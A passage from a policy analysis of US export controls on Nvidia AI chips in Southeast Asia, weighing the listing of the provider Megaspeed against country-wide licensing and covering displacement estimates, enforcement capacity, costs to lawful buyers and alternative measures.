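A data centre is much harder to replace. One of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks draws about 120 kilowatts. If all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought were in racks like that, they would need about 227 megawatts, not counting cooling. A successor would have to find a site with that much electricity and then wait for chips. New orders for Nvidia's B300 take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

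Most new operators also depend on credit. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that after the November rule, lenders slowed four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data centres that serve Chinese technology companies. No deal had reportedly collapsed.

Credit is less of an obstacle if the customer pays in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary appears to have done with Megaspeed. Chinese banks can also lend. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed became the region's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in under three years. A wealthy customer could therefore create another firm like it, but that would take much longer than registering a shell company.

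Customers who only rent chips can move their work within days if a neighbouring provider has spare servers. The cost of building a new data centre therefore keeps them from moving only while the existing ones are full.

### A simple model

The effect of each measure can be written as a short formula. Let D be the number of chips diverted through a country each year. If one firm handles a share *a* of them, and a share *r* of that firm's trade returns through other local firms, then listing the firm cuts diversion by:

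D × a × (1 − r)

A country-wide restriction stops a share *e* of all the diverted chips. If a share *s* of what it stops moves to other countries, the cut is:

D × e × (1 − s)

As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 chips are diverted (D) and the firm handles half of them. If 60 per cent of the firm's trade moves to its competitors after the listing, the listing stops 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4,000 chips. If licensing would stop 70 per cent of the diverted chips, but half of those would move through other countries instead, licensing stops 20,000 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 7,000 chips.

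The restriction stops 3,000 more diverted chips than the listing, but it may also keep chips from lawful buyers. If it withholds 20,000 lawful chips, that is about 7 for each extra diverted chip it stops. This ratio depends heavily on *r*. If 90 per cent of the listed firm's trade returned through other firms, the listing would stop only 1,000 chips. The restriction would then stop 6,000 more than the listing and withhold about 3 lawful chips for each extra diverted chip stopped.

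With the other numbers unchanged, listing the firm stops more trade than the restriction if less than 30 per cent of the firm's trade resumes through other local firms, or if more than about 71 per cent of the trade stopped by licensing moves abroad. Someone who believes that smugglers can easily change companies but not countries will therefore prefer the restriction.

The first formula slightly overstates how many chips a listing stops, because a listed firm's trade can also move abroad. If another 10 per cent of that trade did, the listing in the example would stop 3,000 chips instead of 4,000.

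The effect of a listing depends as much on the firm's share of the trade when it is listed as on whether other firms replace it. Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off long before BIS listed it, so Megaspeed's share of new Nvidia chips may have been close to zero by then, and the listing could have had little effect even if no other firm took its place. Chris McGuire could therefore be right that the listing achieved nothing, but that would not show that listings fail in general, because an earlier one might have stopped a great deal of trade.

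### Evidence on replacement firms

Nobody appears to have measured *r* for AI chips. The Mayrow and Garantex cases suggest it can be high, but traders and cryptocurrency exchanges are much easier to replace than data centres.

Chinese companies that BIS put on the Entity List have also found other ways to get computing power. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, used cloud providers and rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, was accused of buying banned components through intermediaries. Both listed companies were customers rather than providers. Their cases show that demand can continue after a listing, but not how much of it does.

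Nvidia's decision to stop supplying Megaspeed, its largest buyer in Southeast Asia, in June 2025 is closer to a real test. Purchase orders from the region surged over the following year, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026). Other buyers evidently increased their orders by more than enough to replace Megaspeed's.

This is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because the region was having a data-centre boom and many of the new orders would have come even if Nvidia had still been selling to Megaspeed. Most of them may also have been lawful. To estimate *r*, an investigator would have to know what Megaspeed's customers did next, especially whether Alibaba's subsidiary signed contracts with other providers in the second half of 2025. An investigator could learn that from a licence application or a subpoena, but not from trade totals.

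There is no public evidence yet of a company created to replace Megaspeed after the listing on 23 November 2026, but it is too early to expect any because ordering chips takes so long. Megaspeed's unlisted subsidiaries are the most obvious candidates to replace it, since they already exist and know the customers.

### Where buyers would go if the five countries were closed

Licensing already covers Vietnam and several other Asian countries besides the five. A smuggler could still avoid it by ordering from India, the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan or most of Europe, among other places. A shell company can move to these places easily, but smugglers would have to find new warehouses, freight agents and perhaps customs officers willing to ignore the shipments.

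Tenants and data-centre owners have fewer choices. A provider in Johor can't move its building and electricity supply to Osaka. Its Chinese customers can leave more easily, but the control on rented computing power applies worldwide. Moving to Japan therefore helps them only if they stay below the 12 million TPP threshold, their new provider ignores the rule, or BIS approves the licence.

Small, separate rentals suit inference (running finished models for users) better than training. A Chinese developer could therefore spread its inference over several countries but would struggle to move a large training cluster.

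Chinese developers had started looking beyond Asia before the rule came out. On 6 November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, wanted remote access to chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Moonshot was mainly interested in inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The rule can't have caused these enquiries, though fear of new controls may have.

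Some of the trade could move to Japan or Finland, but Garcia Herrero says it is unclear whether Chinese companies can find replacements for Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero mentions deals in Japan that are already under review and ByteDance's data centres in Finland, which the rule may cover.

The trade could also move to the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely. It thinks Chinese companies probably also rent from data centres in the United States, but prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If the rule pushed more of them to American data centres, the US government would lose some of the benefit of the restriction but could see more of what they were doing.

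Some demand may go to Chinese chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100. On that measure, a company would need between 2.2 and 4 of these chips to replace one H100, and China's main chipmaker has limited capacity to produce them. This shift would harm the US goal less than a move to another country, because Chinese companies would get less computing power for their money.

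### Evidence of movement between countries

The best evidence that controls can move the trade across borders predates the five-country rule. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved AI training to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia from April 2025, when Washington moved to tighten its controls. They mostly rented the chips, which was lawful, so the controls on sales to China were shifting demand from buying to renting as well as to other countries.

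It is harder to say whether the October 2023 rule had the same effect. That rule covered Vietnam but not Malaysia, where the data-centre industry grew rapidly afterwards. Smugglers may have chosen Malaysia because exports there needed no licence, but lawful companies were moving there anyway for land and electricity.

A better test would compare imports of AI servers into restricted and unrestricted countries before and after November 2023. If displacement was large, imports should have fallen in Vietnam, relative to their earlier trend, and risen in Malaysia. The comparison would still be difficult, because customs categories can combine AI servers with ordinary ones, and the figures would include lawful sales. Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports for signs of the November 2026 rule's impact. Analysts would also need to watch imports into India, Japan and other possible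 alternatives to measure displacement.

#### Prices after the November rule

Prices provide some early evidence. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing capacity, tracks the price of renting a B300. According to Stan, Liquid Compute's index fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 on 24 November. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said that Asian providers who had been selling to Chinese companies now had "excess capacity" and were trying to sell it to American customers.

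If Chinese customers had moved to data centres in other countries, they would still be renting as many chips, and rents would probably not have fallen. The drop suggests some of their demand left the rental market, at least temporarily. But the rule had been in force for only five days by 24 November, and part of the fall may have come before it took effect. Chinese companies had also been rushing to secure capacity before any new restrictions, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November, so October's rents may have been unusually high. Rents in late November were still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. Jain also has a commercial interest in matching these sellers with buyers, and named none of them.

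Prices in China, by contrast, rose. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. Just over two weeks later, Stan reported that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. If both prices are for the same equipment, the increase was up to about a fifth.

A higher price could mean that fewer smuggled chips were getting through, or that companies that used to rent abroad were now trying to buy smuggled hardware. The model leaves out this displacement from lawful rental to diversion, which would increase D, the number of chips that smugglers try to move. Either way, a higher price gives smugglers more money to spend on false papers and bribes, and more reason to take risks.

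These figures come from an unusual period in which Nvidia told its local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). While a suspension lasts, local buyers, honest or not, can't get new chips through those partners. The share of diverted chips that licensing stops will become clearer only after BIS starts approving applications. The share that moves abroad may take longer to become clear, because a provider in another country would also have to wait months for new chips.

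### How quickly BIS can find the next firm

Displacement to another firm also depends on how long the new firm can operate before BIS finds it. Suppose that BIS lists a company, a successor eventually takes over all its trade, and BIS then finds and lists the successor. If this keeps happening, the share of the trade that survives is:

r = months to find ÷ (months to find + months to replace)

The table uses invented replacement times of one month for a shell company and 18 months for a data centre. The longer detection time, 24 months, is roughly how long the US government took to list Megaspeed after opening its inquiry.

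| Offender | *r* if BIS takes 24 months | *r* if BIS takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Data centre | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Three-quarters of the shell company's trade continues even with quick detection. Listing data centres stops less than half of the trade, but could stop most of it if investigations were faster. These results assume that no existing competitor has room to take over the business sooner.

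BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas to do this work in 2025, according to a U.S. House bill. Many of them covered several countries, and dozens of countries had no officer. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the bureau's budget request would allow it to raise the number to 30, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports.

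These officers inspect buyers and delivered goods. Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, calls these inspections end-use checks. According to the House bill, there were more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in the 2024 financial year, an average of about 23 per country for every kind of controlled product. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once a year would take about five times the average number of checks per country.

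If 11 officers had made all the checks, each would have done about 127, or more than two a week. In practice they have had help from the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American exports. A report on firearms by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that without guidance for these staff, BIS could not be reasonably sure that they were qualified and impartial. The same concern would apply to AI chips if trade-promotion staff had to inspect the customers of a company as important to American exports as Nvidia.

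A check also takes more skill when the goods are AI servers. An inspector has to match serial numbers to the sales records and make sure that the chips are still inside the machines. Counting racks would not be enough, as the chipless racks in Indonesia showed. Even a successful visit confirms only where the chips were that day.

Investigations at home are slow too. A former senior BIS agent said many agents might be managing 30 cases at a time, and that complicated cases would take years with that caseload (Export Compliance Daily, *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach*, 2025). In February 2026 David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, encouraged Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases (Mondaq, *BIS Budget Request FY2027*).

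BIS is getting more money. GAO found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in the 2013 financial year to 585 in 2024, but that it had no long-term staffing plan. For 2026, BIS (2025) asked for $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice what it received in 2024. Congress approved a 23 per cent increase in the bureau's budget, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The two figures cover different parts of the budget, but the increase seems well short of what BIS wanted. New officers also need training and a host government's permission before they can work abroad.

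Country-wide licensing could make up for some of this shortage, because a new firm would have to apply to BIS before it got any chips. BIS would probably notice a sudden series of large applications from an unfamiliar company, whereas without licensing it might not hear of another firm like Megaspeed until the firm's purchases had reached billions of dollars. But a smuggler can lie on an application, and BIS would need the same few officers to visit the address and check.

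## What a country-wide restriction costs lawful buyers and friendly governments

On 26 November 2026, a week after the five-country rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of the losses in the region began before the rule came out, and others come from the part of the rule that applies worldwide, so the halt is weaker evidence than it seems that a country-wide restriction harms lawful buyers more than action against one provider.

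### Nvidia's halt to shipments

Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to three unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, although Yicai Global had called it that. Nvidia declined to comment, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). By 6 December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed.

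Much of the halt may be compliance with the law. A locally owned data centre in any of the four countries has needed a licence since 19 November, and few if any buyers could have obtained one within a week. The halt goes further than the law if it also covers American-owned buyers, who are exempt, or goods already on their way that qualify for the 30-day allowance, but whether it does is not publicly known. Brazil's absence from the halt suggests that the law is not the whole explanation, because the rule treats Brazil like the other four countries. Nvidia may have had few orders there, or it may have been especially nervous about the region where Megaspeed did business.

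Suppliers have good reason to stop more sales than the law requires. Suppose a server maker can make a $10 million profit by selling $100 million of servers to a Thai provider. If the sale turns out to be unlawful, the maximum civil penalty could be $200 million, and BIS would not have to prove intent. At that penalty, the sale is not worth the risk if the chance of being caught in a violation exceeds 5 per cent. BIS often settles for less than the maximum, but the supplier also risks prosecution and the loss of its export privileges, which this calculation leaves out.

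The supplier gives up even less than $10 million, because while chips are scarce it can sell the same servers to a buyer in Texas or Osaka and lose almost nothing. The Thai provider therefore bears the cost of the supplier's caution. Supermicro and Nvidia have more reason than most to be careful, since prosecutors have charged a Supermicro co-founder and Congress is investigating Nvidia. Some in the industry hoped for looser enforcement after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, but the Financial Times' sources saw little sign that the company would hold back from carrying out the rule.

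BIS can do only so much about this. It can tell Nvidia which sales are legal, but it can't make Nvidia sell.

### What the region has lost so far

The losses reported in November have at least three causes: the Megaspeed scandal, the control on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and the licence requirement for the five countries. Only the losses caused by the licence requirement are a cost of restricting a country. The table separates costs reported to have already occurred from forecasts and from complaints by companies with an interest in the outcome.

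| Reported cost | Kind of evidence | Most likely cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTL Power, a Malaysian data-centre owner, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value | Observed, by 13 November | Possible exposure to Megaspeed | Teoh |
| Banks paused about half of financing deals for new Malaysian data centres | Observed by unnamed bankers, by 13 November | The scandal and expected controls | Teoh |
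| Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | Observed by unnamed sources | Plans to rent to ByteDance | TechSpot |
| Nvidia withheld servers from four countries | Observed by unnamed sources | The country-wide requirement, at least in part | The Straits Times |
| Up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built | Forecast by a former project manager | Loss of Chinese customers | Mustaffa |
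| Tens of thousands of Malaysian workers could be affected | Forecast by the prime minister | Unclear | The Straits Times |
| Providers do not know how to apply for a licence | Asserted by a cloud executive | The rental control | TechSpot |

The YTL loss and the paused loans came before BIS announced the rule on 16 November. They show that a scandal over one provider can hurt other companies, because shareholders and lenders have to guess who else did business with it. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens a probe into a company, "no lender will touch you". Listings also affect data-centre operators. Mustaffa reports that after BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's investment agency had to tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

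Action against a single provider is less precise than its supporters tend to assume. But some of the pause in lending came from fear of wider controls, since the bankers expected the pause to last until Washington made its position clear, which they thought could take up to six months.

Aolani would probably have had the same trouble in any country. It planned to rent advanced computing power to ByteDance, and a large rental of that kind would also need a licence in Japan, unless it was for a recommender system. Of the harms observed so far, only the shipment halt clearly results from the country-wide requirement, and nobody has published an estimate of what the halt costs buyers.

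### What could still be lost

In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment, 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved. In Thailand, the projects at stake are worth 750 billion baht (more than US$20 billion), according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026).

Most of this is still only planned. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects would draw up to 23,500 megawatts if all ran at full power, but the industry puts the country's current capacity at about 1,400 megawatts, or 6 per cent of that. Some of the rest would never have been built even without a restriction. The former project manager who expects half of the signed capacity to disappear told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and could still be better off after paying a penalty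 for not using it. He also said they had reserved half of the signed capacity for Chinese clients. He seems to assume that nearly all of those clients will leave and nobody will replace them.

Approvals in Malaysia were also slowing before the rule. Teoh gives 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of the year, which leaves about 27.7 billion for the third quarter, 42 per cent below the first half's quarterly average. Approvals are uneven because a few projects are very large, but anyone who compares a weak fourth quarter with the first half will blame the rule for a slowdown that started earlier.

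Nvidia's own exposure is harder to judge. TechSpot reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent in a year. That total includes some sales to Taiwan and China, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 financial year, or under $2.6 billion, but that figure excludes Malaysia, where much of the new capacity is.

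### How long a licence takes

Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in the 2023 financial year. Of the about 38,000 applications it handled, BIS denied 2 per cent and returned some others without a decision. These figures cover every kind of controlled product. The same Reuters report described thousands of applications stuck at the bureau, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

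Under the export regulations, officials are supposed to decide a licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days. But that limit excludes time spent checking the buyer or seeking assurances from a foreign government, and a large order of AI chips could easily require both. President Trump announced AI deals in the Gulf in May 2025, but even with his support, the Commerce Department took six months to authorise the sales to G42 and Humain, which it did that November.

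A provider that rents out 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips around the clock, at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each, takes in about $5.2 million a month. A delay of 38 days would cost it $6.6 million in revenue, and a delay of six months more than $31 million. It would lose less in profit, because it would not be paying for electricity and might not yet have paid for the chips, but it would still owe interest on an empty building.

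However, the wait for a licence can overlap with the 26 to 40 weeks that new B300 orders already take. If the seller applies when the buyer places the order, a decision within 38 or even 90 days need not delay delivery. The buyers hit hardest are those whose servers were due in November and December 2026, because they had already waited for the chips and then found that they also needed a licence. For later orders, the harm depends on whether BIS takes weeks or most of a year to decide. If it decides quickly, the country-wide requirement will have caused a sharp but temporary disruption.

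### How the governments responded

Singapore asked for better access but did not publicly demand that Washington withdraw the rule. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said they were consulting affected companies and discussing with US authorities how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore seems to want approved local companies to get chips more easily.

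On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply and that the rules would give investors "clear direction", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He also wanted Washington to explain how licensing would work and how it would affect services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was calling the matter quite worrying, though under control for now. He told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the rule would affect them.

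Anwar's warning about tens of thousands of workers concerns the semiconductor industry, which is much older in Malaysia than the data-centre boom. Data centres need few permanent staff, and requiring a licence for their servers would not obviously threaten jobs in a chip factory. Until the ministers report back, his figure is better evidence of the industry's size than of the rule's effect.

Even Malaysia's acceptance of the rule is less clear than it sounded. The Straits Times reported that Anwar told parliament he could accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. The five-country rule instead restricts advanced chips that enter Malaysia or are transferred within it. He may have been describing a different part of the trade talks.

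Those talks have already caused friction between Malaysia and China. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to cooperate on export controls. China's Commerce Ministry objected the following month and urged Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. A year later, the United States restricted Malaysia anyway. Other governments could reasonably conclude that promising to cooperate antagonizes China and does little to protect them from US restrictions. Anwar, who is seeking a common ASEAN position, said he might raise the matter with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto.

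Thailand's government was the calmest. Its Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule was not an import ban and said that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, Bangkokbiznews reported on 18 November. That figure is not very reassuring, because US law also covers Nvidia chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships directly to Thailand. The Finance Ministry was more candid, saying that it expected chips to take somewhat longer to arrive but thought the rule might help bring order to the Thai industry, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).

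### Honest buyers and other companies' violations

A Malaysian university that wants one server now needs US permission, mainly because of what other companies in the region may have done. Supporters of licensing reply that the requirement is meant to check buyers, not punish them. BIS denies only 2 per cent of applications, which gives this reply some support. But the denial rate for AI chips may differ from that average, and BIS has not yet shown how it will treat orders from the five countries.

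The university usually can't submit to the check by itself. The seller normally applies, and a seller with more orders than chips has little reason to do so for a small buyer. A server with eight H200 chips has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold in the rental control, but the paperwork for it may not be much lighter than for a hundred racks. Small buyers could therefore go without chips even if BIS would have approved all their orders.

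Companies in the region also complain about the process. In The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026), Malaysian industry leaders and economists call for guidance and support for companies dealing with the licensing rules. The cloud executive quoted by the Financial Times said "no one knows how to apply" for the licence that providers with Chinese customers must obtain within 90 days. That is an exaggeration, because BIS has had an online application system for years. But providers have reason to be confused about who needs a licence, since the rule is unclear on how to add up rentals to several Chinese customers.

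The reply about checks justifies asking buyers questions, but it does not explain why honest buyers should bear the burden of answering them. That burden would be easier to defend if BIS decided on small orders quickly.

### Whether buyers will turn to Chinese chips

Nvidia and Microsoft have both warned that strict licensing drives customers to Chinese suppliers. The obvious one, Huawei, has had few chips to sell abroad. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

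Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, against 40,000 for each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks. If Huawei met its target of 600,000 chips, they would have the same combined TPP as about 188,000 of those Nvidia chips. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, though some were probably older and slower. Huawei also has plenty of demand at home. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in Johor partly because they can't get enough good ones in China, and TechSpot reports that the leading Chinese labs still rely heavily on Nvidia to develop their flagship models.

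Huawei's early attempts to export AI chips were small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that it had offered quantities in the low thousands to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, without any known deal. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

Legal risk is another deterrent. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China's Commerce Ministry answered that anyone who helped enforce this restriction could be breaking Chinese law. A Thai company would risk trouble with the United States by buying the chips and with China by publicly refusing them on Washington's orders.

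The argument that Huawei has too little capacity to replace Nvidia is therefore strong for the next year or so, at least for large data centres, but weaker for governments that want a modest national system. If Huawei exported just 5 per cent of its planned 910C output, those 30,000 chips would match about 130 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, four times what Indosat reportedly bought. That would be a small share of Southeast Asia's demand but might be enough for several countries' public services. A buyer that has seen Nvidia's deliveries stop within a week also has a reason to want a second supplier, even a worse one, as soon as one has chips to spare.

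### The advantage for American providers

The exemption for American-owned companies could take business from local ones. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) says the exemption may give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand while other operators face tighter controls. If BIS takes six months to approve a Thai provider's order, an American competitor can install the same chips and sign up the customers in the meantime. Brazil's software association, ABES, has made a similar complaint.

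The exemption also explains much of why Thai officials are calm about the rule. Thailand's Board of Investment said the rule would not affect the country because its main digital investors are American companies with established reporting standards, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand could keep most of its investment under the rule while its own cloud companies fall behind. Malaysia has similar reasons to favour American investors. Google has a US$15 billion project there, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026.

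The local companies most at risk from a country-wide restriction are those that buy chips and rent out the computing power. Most of the region's data centres rent space to other companies instead, so a Malaysian data centre owner might avoid losses by replacing a Chinese tenant with an American one that can still get chips.

Defenders of the exemption usually argue that the United States can supervise its own companies more easily. That is a fair reason for lighter checks on Microsoft than on a newly registered company in Johor. It is a less convincing reason to exclude NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, which runs data centres in both Malaysia and Virginia, because BIS could fine NTT or inspect its American sites.

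It is too early to tell whether American providers have gained customers. If Nvidia's halt covers them too, they have not yet been able to use their advantage. Comparing delivery dates for exempt and licensed buyers over the next year would show how large the advantage is.

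## Measures between punishing one provider and restricting a country

The United States has options besides listing a provider or requiring export licenses for a whole country. It can press the host government to police the trade, approve some providers in advance, require providers to identify their customers, or require chips to report their location. Several of these measures work better together, because one can supply information needed to carry out another.

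| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-government permits and customs checks | Local traders and officials | Officials may not know which chips came in | Yes, in Malaysia and Singapore |
| Trade-agreement clauses | The host country's exporters, if a dispute leads to tariffs | The promises are vague | Malaysia signed one in October 2025 |
| Advance approval of providers | Providers that apply | It favours large companies | Yes for factories, but no known case for data centres under the standing scheme |
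| Customer checks | Providers and their customers | Customers can hide behind resellers | A condition of some chip sales to China since January 2026 |
| Monitoring by Nvidia | Nvidia and the providers | Nvidia profits from the sales it polices | Yes, on a limited scale |
| Location verification | Chip designers and providers | It does not reveal who is using the chip | Partly, in Nvidia's own tool |

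### Permits and customs checks in the host country

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia, under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, the country's main export control law. It told companies to notify it at least 30 days before a shipment. The permit requirement followed a threat of country-wide licensing, as did the UAE's export control law of 2007.

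A trader who wants to send servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen needs permission from both the American and Malaysian governments. Shipping without Malaysian permission is an offence in Malaysia, so a Malaysian court can jail a company director whom American courts can't reach.

Malaysia's permit requirement covers chips that leave the country, but officials have poor records of the chips that arrive. A customs officer who doesn't know that a company imported 500 servers can't notice that 200 of them are gone. Smugglers are also unlikely to apply for a permit, and there are no publicly known prosecutions for failing to get one. Malaysia could close much of this gap by making importers register the serial numbers of advanced chips and report any later sale. Honest importers would have some extra paperwork but wouldn't have to wait for approval.

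Singapore has no equivalent permit for chips that only the United States controls. Its customs service and police instead look for false declarations and fraud. This works well against a buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers are going, but less well if someone at the supplier is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. It is then harder to show that the buyer deceived anyone. Singapore could solve this by making it an offence to re-export advanced chips without a Singapore permit, but that would bring it closer to enforcing another country's unilateral controls, which it has long declined to do.

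Neither country's measures affect rentals, since the chips stay where they are.

### Export-control clauses in trade agreements

In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls, bring its own controls closer to American ones and keep its companies from undermining them. A framework for a trade deal between the United States and Thailand, announced the same day, also mentioned cooperation on export controls.

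A clause like this can cover conduct that a permit does not, because it commits the whole government. The main pressure behind it is the threat of higher tariffs, so a dispute over chips may cost Malaysian companies that make furniture or rubber gloves. Tariffs are also poorly suited to this purpose, because both governments have many other reasons to raise or lower them.

Cooperation is hard to measure. Malaysia could truthfully say that it had created a permit and answered American questions, and the United States could still correctly object that Malaysia didn't know who was importing Nvidia chips.

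The AI Diffusion Rule offered governments a clearer bargain: a higher national chip cap in return for an agreement with Washington. According to The FPS Review, the agreement would have covered clean energy as well as export control and technology security. BIS dropped the rule before it could test this bargain, but the idea of a specific reward is sound. For example, a new agreement could require Malaysia to keep an import register and act on American tip-offs within 60 days. If Malaysia did both for a year, the United States would have to lift the licence requirement.

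### Approving providers in advance

Since 2007, BIS has run the Validated End-User scheme for trusted foreign buyers. An approved company can receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment, and in return it keeps records, sends reports and accepts inspections. BIS opened the scheme to data centres in autumn 2024. A provider that orders chips every few months could go through one long review instead of a dozen short ones.

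The committee that manages the Entity List also decides on these approvals, but the voting rules are reversed. Approving a company requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a provider out, while removing an approved company requires only a majority.

The Diffusion Rule expanded the scheme, but BIS is not publicly known to have approved any data centre under the scheme before abandoning the rule. JD Supra reports that approved data centres would have had to meet the rule's baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026. BIS had abandoned the rule eight months before that date, so there is no record of whether the obligations worked or what they cost.

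An obvious objection to approval is that it favours companies that can afford lawyers and security staff. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argued that the Diffusion Rule's approval scheme was designed to help Google, Microsoft and Amazon against foreign providers and smaller cloud companies. Regulators could reduce this advantage by setting lighter requirements for small providers, which have fewer servers to divert.

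The closest working example is in the Gulf, where the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain individually. IBS Electronics, a components supplier, reports that both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS monitors, to prevent resale and indirect access by unauthorised parties. Both had strong backing from their governments and from President Trump. A start-up in Johor would have neither, so these approvals don't show that an ordinary provider could get one.

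Approved companies also can't be sure of keeping their status. In August 2025 BIS announced it was withdrawing Validated End-User approval from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, without accusing either of diversion. A provider that borrows for ten years to build a data centre would want to know that BIS could withdraw its approval only for specified misconduct.

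### Customer checks and lists of remote users

BIS has already written detailed customer checks for its January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, where they are among the conditions for case-by-case review. Some of the conditions protect American buyers. For example, the exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders in the United States, and that the chips sent to China and Macau will together have no more than half the total computing power of the chips of the same model sold for use in the United States.

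Other conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the same rule, would suit a data centre in any country:

- **Customer screening.** The exporter must get a description of how the data centre checks its customers and pass it to BIS. The checks must keep out military users and companies on the Entity List, including those that would only use the chips remotely.
- **Remote users.** The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are in China, Russia or six other places, or that have a parent company there.
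- **Trained models.** A data centre that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. It may not give prohibited users remote access to those models either.
- **Physical security.** The exporter must describe how the data centre protects the chips.
- **Independent testing.** An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed.

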